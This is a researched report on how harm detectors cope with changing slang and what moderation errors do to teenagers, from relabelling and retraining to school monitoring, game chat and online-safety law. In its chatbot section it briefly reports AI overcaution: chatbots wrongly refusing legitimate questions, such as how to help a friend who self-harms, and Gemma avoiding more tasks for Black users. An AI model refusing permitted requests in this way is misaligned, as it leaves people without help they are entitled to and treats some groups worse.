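Deleting all the old labels creates the opposite problem. "Snowflake" still means a flake of snow, and the old examples may be the detector's best evidence of that sense. If that sense makes up 3% of current uses, there is about a 30% chance that none of the 40 new examples contains it. A detector trained only on those examples could flag weather reports as harmful.

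Rereading the 100 old examples is safer and takes about 50 minutes. The team can then change only the labels that are no longer right. The weather reports are still harmless, but they may be more common in the old examples than in current use. The team can correct this by giving old examples less weight in training. If each old example counted a tenth as much as a new one, the pooled share in this case would be 49% after 40 new labels, even before any relabelling.

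### Retraining from scratch

Retraining from scratch means training a fresh copy of a general language model on all the labels that are still valid. The computing required depends on how much of the model the team trains. LionGuard 2, the Singaporean detector, requires training only a small classifier on top of an OpenAI model that turns text into numbers. In a pilot test, Tan and colleagues trained an early version in 60 seconds on an ordinary processor, while fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 on the same task took 16 hours on a specialised AI chip. The small classifier had a slightly higher F1 on the researchers' own test (82.9 against 82.1) but a lower one on a public test of Singlish (85.8 against 89.8).

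Retraining takes 60 seconds, so a team could do it every day, and collecting labels would be the slow part. But retraining the small classifier doesn't change the OpenAI model that turns text into numbers for it. If that model gives a new insult and a compliment almost the same numbers, more labels may not help much. Tan and colleagues also point out that if OpenAI updates its model, they may have to retrain and retest the classifier even if the language used in Singapore hasn't changed.

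### Continued training and catastrophic forgetting

A team can also train its current detector further on recent examples alone. This takes less computing than retraining a large model on all the data, and the team doesn't have to keep every old message.

The danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills while learning new ones. Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors on the examples it receives. The same parameters also support its older skills, and if there are no old examples in the training data, nothing counts against a change that damages those skills. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes stored old examples into the new training data. The model then learns to minimise

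(average error on new examples) + λ × (average error on stored examples)

where a larger λ gives more weight to the old examples.

In *Knowledge-guided Continual Learning for Behavioral Analytics Systems*, Senarath and Purohit (2025) trained BERT, a small language model, on hate towards one kind of target after another. With news comments, the order was religion, gender, race, sexuality and disability. They compared training only on the newest data with replaying 500 stored examples, about 3% of the data from the first four stages. In a third method, they made extra versions of the stored examples by replacing words with related ones from Wiktionary. "Accuracy lost" is the average fall from the model's best accuracy on each target to its final accuracy.

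| Training method | Final accuracy | Accuracy lost | Final AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 12.9% | 77.3 points | 0.61 |
| Replay of 500 random examples | 64.2% | 17.3 points | 0.84 |
| Replay with words replaced | 76.2% | 3.5 points | 0.86 |

An ordinary harm detector would lose less than the 12.9% average score suggests. The researchers treated "hateful towards a religion" and "hateful towards a gender" as different labels, so a model that detected the hate but assigned the wrong target was marked wrong. A model that scored about 65% on the last of the five targets and zero on the rest would average 12.9%.

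Replacing words helped even when the software chose the replacements at random, without checking which sense of a word fitted the sentence. Final accuracy without the check was 75.9%, almost the same as with it. Much of the gain may therefore come from more varied old examples rather than from Wiktionary's coverage of slang.

In *ContiGuard*, Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to ordinary moderation, because the labels were always "toxic" and "non-toxic". They altered English comments in nine ways, such as repeating letters or replacing them with numbers, and trained a detector on one kind of alteration after another. Their system, also called ContiGuard, replays stored examples and asks a large language model what each altered text probably means. The table gives accuracy after the last stage, averaged over all the alterations seen.

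| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| New data only | 78.3% |
| Retraining on all the data | 85.9% |
| ContiGuard | 86.5% |
| ContiGuard without stored examples | 84.7% |
| ContiGuard without the language model's hints | 82.0% |

Training on new data alone lowered accuracy by about eight points compared with retraining on everything. Final accuracy ranged from 74.1% to 80.5%, depending on the order of the alterations. Several established methods for preventing forgetting did no better than training on new data alone, and one reached only 63.0%. In ContiGuard, the hints contributed more than the stored examples, probably because "id10t" and "iiiddioott" have the same explanation even though a small detector processes them differently.

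With a fifth of the training data, ContiGuard learned each new kind of alteration in about nine minutes. On a separate set of text that people had altered themselves, it did better when trained on 20% to 60% of the data than on all of it. Kang and colleagues suggest this is because their artificial alterations were more extreme than real ones. The adversarially trained models in *Hatevolution* also failed to improve on real posts, so a team should be wary of filling its training data with invented evasions.

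Replay also preserves labeling mistakes. Neither experiment included old texts whose correct label had changed. If "ok snowflake" is labeled harmless in a stored example, replaying it will keep teaching the detector the old meaning, and a team that measures forgetting against the same old labels will count this as success. Stored examples therefore need the same review as the rest of the training data.

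Storing old messages also raises privacy concerns, especially when teenagers wrote them. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) describes a small experiment in which replaying text the model had generated eliminated forgetting. This might let a team avoid keeping real messages, but the experiment wasn't about harm detection, and a model that writes its own examples may reproduce its outdated associations. According to a theoretical analysis in *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026), forgetting can occur even when a model replays all its old data, depending partly on the order of the tasks.

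### Looking up words at the time of judgement

A team can leave the model unchanged and give it information about a word whenever the word appears. Cui and colleagues built SeTox, which picks out a term that may be new, looks it up with a search engine and uses the results to classify the message. They trained a small Qwen model for this task on 1,595 sentences, including 511 with harmless new terms so that it would not treat every unfamiliar word as an insult.

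They then tested it on 490 harmful Chinese sentences. The last two columns separate terms the original Qwen model already recognized from terms it did not.

| System | Harmful sentences caught | Known terms | Unknown terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 5.9% | 6.3% | 5.5% |
| Original Qwen model | 62.1% | 71.3% | 52.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.8% | 92.1% | 91.5% |
| SeTox | 92.9% | 91.7% | 94.1% |

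SeTox improved most on unknown terms, where a search should help most. Its published scores imply that it wrongly flagged only about 2 of the 134 harmless sentences, so the improvement did not come from flagging everything. On toxic and harmless text without new terms, its accuracy was 93.2%, the same as the original model's.

The gain over the original model combines the effects of searching and extra training. Searching was also certain to be useful in this test, because every insult in it had an explanation online. Gemini 3 Flash, a much larger general model without the special training, came within about a point of SeTox.

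A team could instead look terms up in its own records, which can include slang that nobody has explained online. *Explain the Flag* (2026) describes one way to start such a collection, in which a language model combined Wiktionary definitions into one description per term, covering all its uses and marking the derogatory ones. A description that gave only the insulting sense might lead a model to flag harmless uses too. Anyone can edit Wiktionary, though, so a team that automatically copies its definitions lets strangers influence the detector.

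Past decisions can serve as examples in the same way. Majumdar and colleagues compared such examples with a written policy for labelling Bluesky posts. They gave models ten moderated posts for each type of violation and ten safe posts. On random posts, Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.59 with examples and 0.60 with the full policy. Gemma 4 caught 92% of the harmful posts with examples and 67% with the policy, but its precision was lower with examples (0.31, compared with 0.42). Examples also made Gemma more than six times slower. They multiplied the cost of labelling the whole benchmark by 2.7 for Gemini and by 32 for GPT-5.6, partly because many of the examples contained images.

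Using the moderated posts most similar to the one under review as examples made results worse, because the models flagged too much. A possible reason is that the researchers chose the violating examples for similarity but not the safe ones, so a harmless post appeared with the violations it most resembled. For slang, a team should probably retrieve similar examples of both harmless and harmful use, such as one post that uses "you ate that up" as praise and one that uses it as mockery.

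### Rewriting the policy

Some models can apply a policy that they did not see in training. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy and a text, reasons about how the policy applies and returns a decision. It is based on an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements. OpenAI reports that changing this tool's policies is faster than retraining a classifier. When the company releases a new AI model, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks.

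The table comes from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). In one test, OpenAI gave models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the experts' labels for all of them. The last two columns give F1 on OpenAI's public moderation dataset and on ToxicChat, a set of messages to a chatbot.

| Model | All policies correct | OpenAI dataset | ToxicChat |
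|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, before the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| OpenAI's internal tool | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |

The first column uses a strict standard, counting a model as correct only when it gets all five policies right. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five unrelated policies would meet that standard only 47% of the time. The gains on the two public datasets are smaller, at two to three points.

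OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than a model that reasons from a written policy. Reasoning about every message is also slow and takes a lot of computing power, up to 16% of the total in some of OpenAI's launches. A sensible compromise is to edit the policy when a term first appears, then train a classifier that needs less computing power once there are enough labels.

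The results above don't show whether a model changes its decisions when its policy changes, but *SingGuard* (2026) tests this with policies that contradict what models usually treat as harmful. Models gave the right answer in 68% to 76% of cases when a policy allowed something usually forbidden, but in only 38% to 57% when it forbade something usually allowed. A version of SingGuard, a guard model built to follow changing policies, did best in the second, harder case.

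A team that adds a new insult to its policy is also adding a restriction, so the team can't assume the model will enforce it. But this restriction may be easier to enforce than those in this test, which required models to forbid things they treated as safe. Models already treat insults as harmful, so they only have to classify the new phrase as one.

An edit can also affect decisions it was not meant to change. In *Classification is a RAG problem*, Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025) tested their employer's system, which retrieves the relevant parts of a hate-speech policy for each text. They added three groups to the policy's list of protected identities: Trump voters, homeless people and furries (a subculture of people who identify with animal characters). The system's F1 on sentences about these groups was 0.97. OpenAI's moderation service scored the same without a policy change,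 so this result alone doesn't show that the edit mattered.

Removing a group from the list gave clearer evidence. With furries removed, the system allowed 99% of sentences about them, including hateful ones, as the edited policy required. But it also caught only 86.4% of attacks on Trump voters, who were still on the list, down from 94.1%. It wrongly flagged 24.5% of harmless sentences about Trump voters, up from 15.1%. Willats and colleagues suspect that overlapping definitions or terms in the policy caused this. They could find the problem only by testing the groups whose rules had not changed.

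Software can also help to write a policy. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches the web and drafts detailed rules from a short description of a type of content. Models did better with its drafts than with definitions alone, and in several areas about as well as with expert-written sections. However, Neumann and Turk (2026) stress in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that a written policy in a prompt can't fully control what a language model does.

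### Checks before release

Whichever method a team uses, it should test the new version on messages written after the newest training example. If it splits its data at random, copies of the same joke may end up in both the training and test sets, and the detector will seem better at handling new language than it is. Tan and colleagues split LionGuard 2's data by date for their test. The test set should include very short messages, because Lee and colleagues found that models explain new words less well without an example of their use. The team should report recall and the false positive rate separately, because F1 also changes when harm becomes rarer, as it did in the yearly posts that Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested.

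The team also needs a test of older harms, such as threats, established slurs, grooming and self-harm. The examples should stay the same from one release to the next so that the team can see any drop in accuracy, but their labels need reviewing. Otherwise, a new version that correctly classifies "snowflake" as an insult could fail the test because the label is outdated.

A team can compare two versions by running both on the same messages and looking at where they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 100 of 5,000 test messages, and the new version is right on 60 of these. Overall accuracy has risen by only 0.4 percentage points. If the versions were equally good, the new one would be right on about 50, with a standard deviation of 5, so 60 is only borderline evidence that it is better. Reading the 40 messages the new version got wrong may be more useful than the overall accuracy, especially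 if many of them come from one group of users.

An overall improvement can hide such a loss. In this invented example, a team tests 10,000 harmless messages.

| Variety of English | Harmless messages | Wrongly flagged before | Wrongly flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 9,000 | 450 (5%) | 360 (4%) |
| African American English (AAE) | 1,000 | 60 (6%) | 120 (12%) |
| All | 10,000 | 510 (5.1%) | 480 (4.8%) |

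False positives have fallen overall but doubled for African American English. The team therefore needs separate results for each dialect and language, including mixed and romanised text, with enough cases in each to tell a real change from chance.

Finally, the team has to choose the threshold again, because a score of 0.80 from the new version may not mean the same as 0.80 from the old one. Suppose 5% of harmless messages scored above 0.80 before the update and 8% do now. In the earlier example of a service with 990,000 harmless messages, keeping the threshold would raise false flags from 49,500 to 79,200. To return to 5%, the team could score 2,000 recent harmless messages and set the threshold so that only 100 of them exceed it. It should then check how much harm the detector still catches, because a higher threshold produces more misses.

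Even a careful test set will omit some of what people write, so before the new version takes any action, the team can run it alongside the old one on live messages and have people label a sample of those the two versions classify differently. The team should also keep the old version ready in case it has to reverse the update.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

A detector can pass a message to a human reviewer when its score is uncertain or, as in the Tamil-English study, when two versions of the message get different results. A more precise rule compares the two decision-makers and sends message x to the reviewer at time t if

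P(reviewer is right about x at time t) ≥ P(detector is right about x)

Suppose a detector has an 85% chance of judging a message correctly. If a reviewer is right 92% of the time at the start of a shift but only 78% of the time at the end, the rule would send them the message at the start of the shift but not at the end.

Most systems that decide when to defer to a human reviewer assume that the reviewer's accuracy stays the same. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, designed one that learns how accuracy tends to change over a session and also uses the reviewer's recent record of right and wrong answers. They cite a study of 197 radiologists reading breast scans, in which the share of healthy scans correctly identified fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning.

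For hate speech, Mou and colleagues used about 25,000 labelled tweets in sequences of ten, with simulated reviewers. The table gives the combined accuracy of detector and reviewer.

| Simulated reviewer's accuracy | Standard method | Method that tracks changes |
|---|---|---|
| Declines steadily | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Rises, then declines | 91.1% | 92.5% |
| Improves with practice | 93.0% | 93.9% |

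The gains of about 0.9 to 1.4 points would mean roughly 90 to 140 fewer errors in 10,000 messages. But at each step, the simulated reviewer was equally likely to be right about every tweet. Real moderators find some messages much harder than others, especially if they don't know the slang or dialect. The researchers used real people's recorded answers only in a picture-labelling test, where accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points for three annotators. The smallest gain could have been due to chance. The researchers warn that nobody has validated the method with real moderators.

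The method also assumes that a message's correct label doesn't change. If a team checks reviewers against outdated labels, those who know a word's new meaning will seem unreliable, and the system will send them fewer messages. The tweets in this experiment come from the smaller dataset that Sap and colleagues examined, in which annotators had labelled most of the AAE tweets offensive. A reviewer who speaks AAE and correctly calls such a tweet harmless would lose credit. The team should therefore score reviewers only on labels it has recently checked. Mou and colleagues add that employers could misuse these records to monitor individual workers.

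If people review only uncertain cases, they miss the detector's confident mistakes. A detector that has learned to treat "snowflake" as harmless may give "ok snowflake" a score of 0.02, and no reviewer will see the message. The system also estimates reviewers' accuracy only from messages they have judged, so if it stops using a tired reviewer, it may not detect when that person has recovered. Sending reviewers a small random sample of all messages, including those the detector is confident about, would help with both problems.

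## Detection in services that teenagers use

A false positive in a game may hide one line of chat, but in school monitoring software it can bring the police. A service therefore has to choose its threshold together with the action that follows a flag. Suppose a response does an amount of good B if a message really is harmful and an amount of damage C if it is harmless. If p is the probability that the message is harmful, the response does more good than damage on average when

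p × B > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C / (B + C)

The next table applies this to a message that may be about self-harm, with invented values.

| Response | Good if the flag is right (B) | Damage if it is wrong (C) | Worth doing if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a helpline | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| A counsellor talks to the pupil | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| Police visit the home | 100 | 200 | 67% |

A pupil, a parent and a head teacher would each choose different values. But with any similar values, a 20% chance that a message is serious justifies a conversation but not a police visit. One detector may therefore need several thresholds.

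### School monitoring

Roughly 1,500 US school districts use software from the company Gaggle to monitor about 6 million students, according to Fortune (2025). The software scans what students write and store in their school accounts for signs of self-harm, bullying or violence.

The best figures on false alarms come from Lawrence, Kansas. Lurye (2025) analysed records that the school district had to release on request, for the Associated Press article *Schools are using AI to spy on students*. Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 from homework. One student said Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

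About one alert in three deserved attention, which is a higher rate than for many detectors when harm is rare. On the values in the table, that rate would justify a quiet conversation but not a call to the police. We can't tell from the records what the software missed, because nobody reviewed the writing it didn't flag. School officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

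Other schools have responded much more forcefully. In August 2023, classmates in a Tennessee school's chat teased a 13-year-old girl about her tan and called her Mexican. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied with a joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle's software flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. According to her mother, officers strip-searched the girl and she spent the night in a cell. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest.

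The sentence contains a threat when read alone, and the teasing before it is the evidence that it was a joke. But the software's flag did not determine the arrest. Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which leaves staff little room to ask questions first. Gaggle's chief executive told Lurye that the school had not used the product as intended and that he wished it had been "a teachable moment".

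In Polk County, Florida, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, and 72 cases, about one in seven, ended in involuntary hospitalisation for a mental health assessment. Some of those pupils may have been in real danger, but the figures don't show how many. A lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center told Lurye that many children remember such an assessment as traumatic, so even a correct flag can harm a pupil if the response is too severe.

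A human reviewer could stop some false alarms before they reach a school. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 monitoring companies. Ten reported flagging activity with AI, but only six reported having a team to review the flags. Twelve monitored students around the clock. Two offered a crisis response in which their own staff could decide to contact the police.

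Few districts publish error rates, and outsiders have had to go to court for records. The Lawrence school district has since replaced Gaggle with another product, ManagedMethods. Student journalists asked for records about the switch, and a federal judge ruled that the district broke the state's open records law by failing to produce them (Lawrence Journal-World, *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law*).

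### Game chat

Wrongly blocking a message in a game may hurt a teammate most. Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) gives the example of a player who swears while warning a friend about a monster behind them. The filter used to replace the whole message with hash marks, so the friend never got the warning.

Roblox now rewrites profanity in chat, so "Hurry tf up!" becomes "Hurry up!", and it tells everyone in the chat that the software changed the text. The rewritten message still counts as a violation, and players who keep swearing still face penalties. Rewriting makes a correct flag less disruptive, but a wrong flag could have a stranger result than replacing the text with hash marks. If the software misinterprets a slang phrase, other players will read words that the sender didn't choose.

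Roblox's filter combines rules that staff can change within minutes, for example after an event in the news, with small specialised models, each trained on samples that Roblox keeps updating with new language. The small models are good at finding banned words, but Roblox acknowledges that they are poor at finding terms whose use is changing. Very large models reason better, but they are too slow to check every message in real time and often produce more false positives, so Roblox sends a message to a large model only when the small ones are uncertain. As with OpenAI's similar arrangement, a new insult that the small models confidently classify as harmless never reaches the large one.

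Roblox reports that the combined system reduced missed attempts to share or request personal information, such as phone numbers, by a factor of 20. Roblox doesn't give the miss rate before or after, or the false positive rate. Personal information is also easier to detect than slang, since a disguised phone number is still a string of digits.

In an earlier experiment, warnings and time-outs reduced the number of filtered messages by 5%. Players may have become more polite, or they may have learned which spellings the filter misses. Penalties from players' abuse reports also fell, by 6%. This is better evidence of improvement because those reports depend on what other players found offensive.

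Time-outs for repeated violations can magnify small differences in error rates. Suppose a player sends 200 harmless messages a day and three flags in a day lead to a time-out. If the filter wrongly flags 0.25% of the messages, the player has about a 1.4% chance of a time-out each day. If it wrongly flags 0.5%, perhaps because the player writes in a dialect it handles badly, the chance is about 8%. Doubling the false positive rate therefore makes wrongful time-outs between five and six times as common. This assumes that errors are independent. If the filter wrongly flags a word the player uses often, the flags will come in clusters and time-outs will be even more frequent.

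### AI chatbots

A chatbot can refuse a request, show crisis information or, where a service offers this, alert a parent. Unlike a school filter, it can also ask what a teenager means. If a teenager writes that they are "done with everything", the chatbot can first ask whether they mean exams or their life.

About 23% of the extracts from chatbot conversations that young people chose to share for the *YouthSafe* dataset were unsafe, but the dataset doesn't measure how often a deployed chatbot responds wrongly.

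A wrongful refusal can do harm even though the user can rephrase the request. A teenager asking how to help a friend who self-harms may take the refusal as a sign that the subject is forbidden, or try again in vaguer words that are harder to interpret. Refusals can also affect some groups more than others. In Haq and Saldías's sentence-completion tasks, Gemma avoided more tasks for users who said they were Black than for those who said they were White.

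Crisis information does little harm if it appears beside an answer, but more if it replaces one. An alert to a parent is closer to the police visit in the table, because nobody can take it back. It may reveal a teenager's sexuality, or go to the person the teenager was writing about. *Beyond the Classroom*, a legal analysis of the school monitoring software Gaggle, argues that Gaggle's monitoring has in some cases exposed students' sexual orientation and put them at risk at home.

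### What removals do to people who self-harm

Social media platforms usually respond to a flagged post by removing it, blurring it or showing it to fewer people. Marchant, Lewis and colleagues asked 5,294 people how such restrictions had affected them (*Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, 2026). About 95% had a history of self-harm, and most were 16 to 24 years old.

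| Why the platform censored or removed a post, according to the person who wrote it | Had experienced this | Found it harmful or extremely harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm content | 12.2% | 59% |
| Visible healed scars | 21.1% | 90% |
| Content about recovery, awareness or positive mental health | 21.1% | 87% |

The paper's abstract reports that about 90% of people found removals harmful, but its results show that this was not true for self-harm content. People were much more likely to be hurt when a platform removed a picture of old scars or a post about recovery. These removals are the most likely to be mistakes, so a false positive may do more damage than a correct flag. Correct removals can still hurt, though, and only 8% of people whose self-harm content was removed found the removal helpful.

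Failing to detect self-harm content also hurts this group. About three-quarters of those with a history of self-harm said they had injured themselves more severely after seeing such content online, and 83% of respondents had seen some without searching for it. Half thought the restrictions that platforms introduced in 2019 made social media safer, but nearly 80% thought restrictions could make someone feel bad or isolated. A restriction may protect people who would have seen a post while isolating the person who wrote it.

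Milder responses had mixed results. More than 90% of respondents said they would probably click on a blurred post. If the warning mentioned self-harm specifically, 35% said they would be less likely to click and 36.5% more likely. Messages offering help did better, as about a third of respondents had contacted one of the services listed. Most respondents (85%) wanted to keep a removed post for themselves while the platform hid it from others. This would protect readers as well as deleting the post entirely, and the writer would lose less.

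Marchant and colleagues surveyed volunteers, fewer than 5% of them men or boys, in 2022, before the UK's new rules. The respondents judged for themselves why a platform had acted. Many of the removals involved photographs, so the answers are better evidence of the consequences of errors than of how often text detectors make them.

### The test of Instagram's teen accounts

Meta introduced Teen Accounts on Instagram in September 2024, with stricter default settings for messages and sensitive content. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) describes how the former Meta employee Arturo Béjar and the research centre Cybersecurity for Democracy tested 47 safety features. They created accounts for imaginary teenagers, parents and hostile adults, and tried each feature in March 2025 and again in June and July. They rated 30 features ineffective or no longer available, 9 helpful but limited,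 and 8 fully working. The 30 included all eight features for sensitive content.

Instagram's Hidden Words feature is supposed to filter offensive language from comments and message requests. The testers used one teen account to send another a message that combined a sexist insult with an instruction to commit suicide, and Instagram delivered it without a warning. The message was in plain English, with no slang or altered spelling, so an outdated vocabulary can't explain the failure. The feature may not have covered messages between those two accounts, but Instagram also failed to hide an abusive comment.

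Meta rejected the findings. According to the BBC's *Instagram teen accounts still show suicide content, study claims*, the company said the report "repeatedly misrepresents our efforts" and that teenagers with these protections saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. It added that some features listed as missing had become part of others. The two positions are partly compatible, because teenagers could see less harmful content on average even if many features fail, but Meta's statement included no figures that would allow a comparison. The test checked whether features worked on a few accounts, so it can't show how often they fail for millions of users.

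A larger audit in 2026 covered four platforms. Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds* reports that 51 of 86 safety features failed, including 20 of 29 on Instagram. Every feature meant to prevent bullying failed. Many features relied on lists of blocked terms, and misspelling a term was enough to get past them. TikTok suggested searches containing a coded name for anorexia to a teen account. TikTok replied that its own review had confirmed its features worked as intended.

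The Reuters reporter Horwitz found the same weakness on Instagram. Meta had blocked a search phrase popular with accounts that promote eating disorders, but the content still appeared when a teen test account searched for the phrase without the space between the words. He also saw internal documents in which Meta's safety staff warned that the company had failed to maintain its automated detection of eating-disorder and self-harm content. A platform can therefore miss harmful content as language changes because nobody is updating the detector.

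### Exposure before and after the Online Safety Act

Since July 2025, the UK's Online Safety Act has required platforms to prevent children from encountering content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The Molly Rose Foundation's *Children’s exposure to suicide, self-harm, and eating disorder content on social media* (2026) compares surveys from before and after that date. The charity is named after a 14-year-old who died after seeing large amounts of such content. The second survey, published in June 2026, covers 1,825 pupils aged 13 to 17 in 21 schools.

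| Seen in the past week | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any high-risk content | 37% | 34% |
| Content that shows self-harm | 15% | 11% |
| Content that makes suicide seem normal or appealing | 9% | 7% |
| Content that encourages eating disorders | 12% | 10% |
| Content about feeling hopeless, despairing or suicidal | 22% | 22% |

The overall fall of three points is not statistically significant. If exposure had not changed, two surveys of this size would differ by that much about 6% of the time, and more often if pupils at the same school tend to see similar content. The fall in content that shows self-harm is more convincing. Among girls, 47% had seen high-risk content in the past week, compared with 23% of boys.

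The surveys also have no comparison group, so exposure might have risen without the Act. Pupils classified the content themselves, so a pupil may have counted a friend's sad post as content about feeling hopeless, the most common category and the one where harm is hardest to define.

None of these figures measures how accurate a platform's detector is. The number of times teenagers see harmful posts is roughly

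harmful posts × (1 − share removed) × average views per remaining post

and only the share removed depends directly on detection. This table starts with 10,000 harmful posts.

| Situation | Share removed | Views per remaining post | Total views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 50 | 100,000 |
| Better detector | 90% | 50 | 50,000 |
| Better detector, but the feed promotes the posts more | 90% | 100 | 100,000 |
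| Same detector, but a more cautious feed | 80% | 10 | 20,000 |

The number of harmful posts a detector misses and the amount of harmful content teenagers see can change independently. Recommendations seem to affect exposure a great deal. About six in ten pupils who saw potentially harmful content saw it in a feed of suggested posts, and 76% of those who saw high-risk content saw some on TikTok. TikTok's users spend longer on it, but even among people who used each platform for 30 minutes to two hours a day, 30% saw such content on TikTok, compared with 13% on Instagram.

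Policy matters too, because a platform may correctly identify a post and decide to allow it. Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*, a Reuters report, describes an internal Meta study in which the company's existing tools failed to detect 98.5% of the "sensitive" content that Meta thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. The tools were built to detect violations of Instagram's rules, and most of this content may not have broken any. The figure shows that Meta had no working detector for its new category, but it doesn't measure how many rule violations the existing tools missed.

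Surveys can also differ because they ask about different things. *Tech firms’ responses to our call for action to protect children* (2026), from the UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom, reports that 73% of 11- to 17-year-olds had seen or heard harmful content in the previous four weeks. That is more than twice the Molly Rose Foundation's figure, but it covers a longer period and includes bullying and hate. The share who recalled bullying content rose from 58% to 62% after the new duties began.

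### What the law requires

UK law sets a goal and leaves much of the method to companies. Ofcom's codes recommend measures, but a company can use alternatives if it records how they meet its duties, including its duty to consider privacy and freedom of expression. Companies also assess their own risks. Wired-Gov's *Ofcom publishes first post-OSA assessment of the tech sector* notes that by December 2025 no service had rated itself "high" risk for exposing children to suicide or self-harm content.

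The rules on detection are becoming more specific. In 2025 Ofcom proposed that platforms use technology to look for suicide and self-harm content proactively, where possible. It published its decisions on that group of proposals on November 16, 2026. Ofcom will also be able to require some companies to use accredited technology once the government approves minimum standards of accuracy, but in May 2026 Ofcom was still waiting for those standards.

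Slang gets little attention. Slides on the children's duties by Lazarus (2026) mention "substitute terms to evade moderation" as context that companies should consider. But Ofcom's four demands of the largest platforms in March 2026 concerned grooming, feeds, product testing and minimum ages, not slang or languages. An accuracy standard would protect teenagers better if it required separate results for recent slang, dialects and mixed-language text.

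In the EU, Article 28 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms that minors can use to take appropriate and proportionate measures for their privacy, safety and security. The article doesn't mention slang or set an accuracy standard for detectors. The Act's rules on language mainly require the largest platforms to disclose information, such as how many moderators they have for each official EU language. *Protection of minors on social media platforms* (2026), a study by the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv), concludes that Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube all violate Article 28, though this is the federation's view and not a court ruling.

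In the United States, Tennessee takes a different approach. Its law regulates what a school does after it learns of a threat but not how reliable the warning has to be. In 2025, Fairplay was urging Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act, which would make social media companies responsible for preventing harm from the design of their products.

The UK government has also decided to rely less on detection. On June 15, 2026, the technology secretary announced a ban on social media companies offering their services to children below a certain age (Kendall (2026), in *June progress statement*). If the ban works, exposure among those children will fall regardless of how well the detectors perform.

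### Monitoring private messages

The strongest reason to monitor private messages is that grooming happens there and the child may not report it. UK police recorded 7,263 offences of sexual communication with a child in a year, according to figures Ofcom cites from the children's charity NSPCC. Schools make a similar argument about suicide. A member of the Lawrence school board defended Gaggle, saying that "sometimes you have to look at the trade for the greater good."

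Scanning messages for harm would reduce the privacy of a very large number of harmless conversations. Most flags would probably be wrong, as they were for every detector that Lu and colleagues tested on real Instagram messages. If every flagged conversation went to a moderator, strangers would mostly be reading harmless conversations.

Monitoring could also discourage teenagers from asking for help. *Beyond the Classroom* argues that flagging words such as "gay" and "queer" deters pupils from seeking support, and a pupil who hears that the words "mental health" triggered an alert might reasonably avoid writing them. This is plausible, but the evidence is mainly arguments and individual cases. A study could test it by measuring how many pupils approach counsellors before and after schools introduce monitoring, and comparing the change with that in similar schools that don't introduce it.

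Some protections don't require reading messages. Snapchat has promised Ofcom that its default settings will stop adult strangers from contacting children in the UK, and Roblox limits chat to similar age groups and trusted friends. These rules depend on knowing people's ages, so people can't get around them by using slang, altering spellings or switching languages. They can still fail in other ways. In March 2025, Béjar found that adults on Instagram could message teenagers who didn't follow them, four years after Meta had said this was no longer possible. Meta had fixed the fault by June.

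Limits on contact from strangers don't help a child whose abuser is a relative, a classmate or someone the child has already accepted as a friend. In those cases, a service could wait to analyse a conversation until someone in it reports a problem. It would then not analyse most private messages, but it would miss children who may not report because they trust the person harming them.
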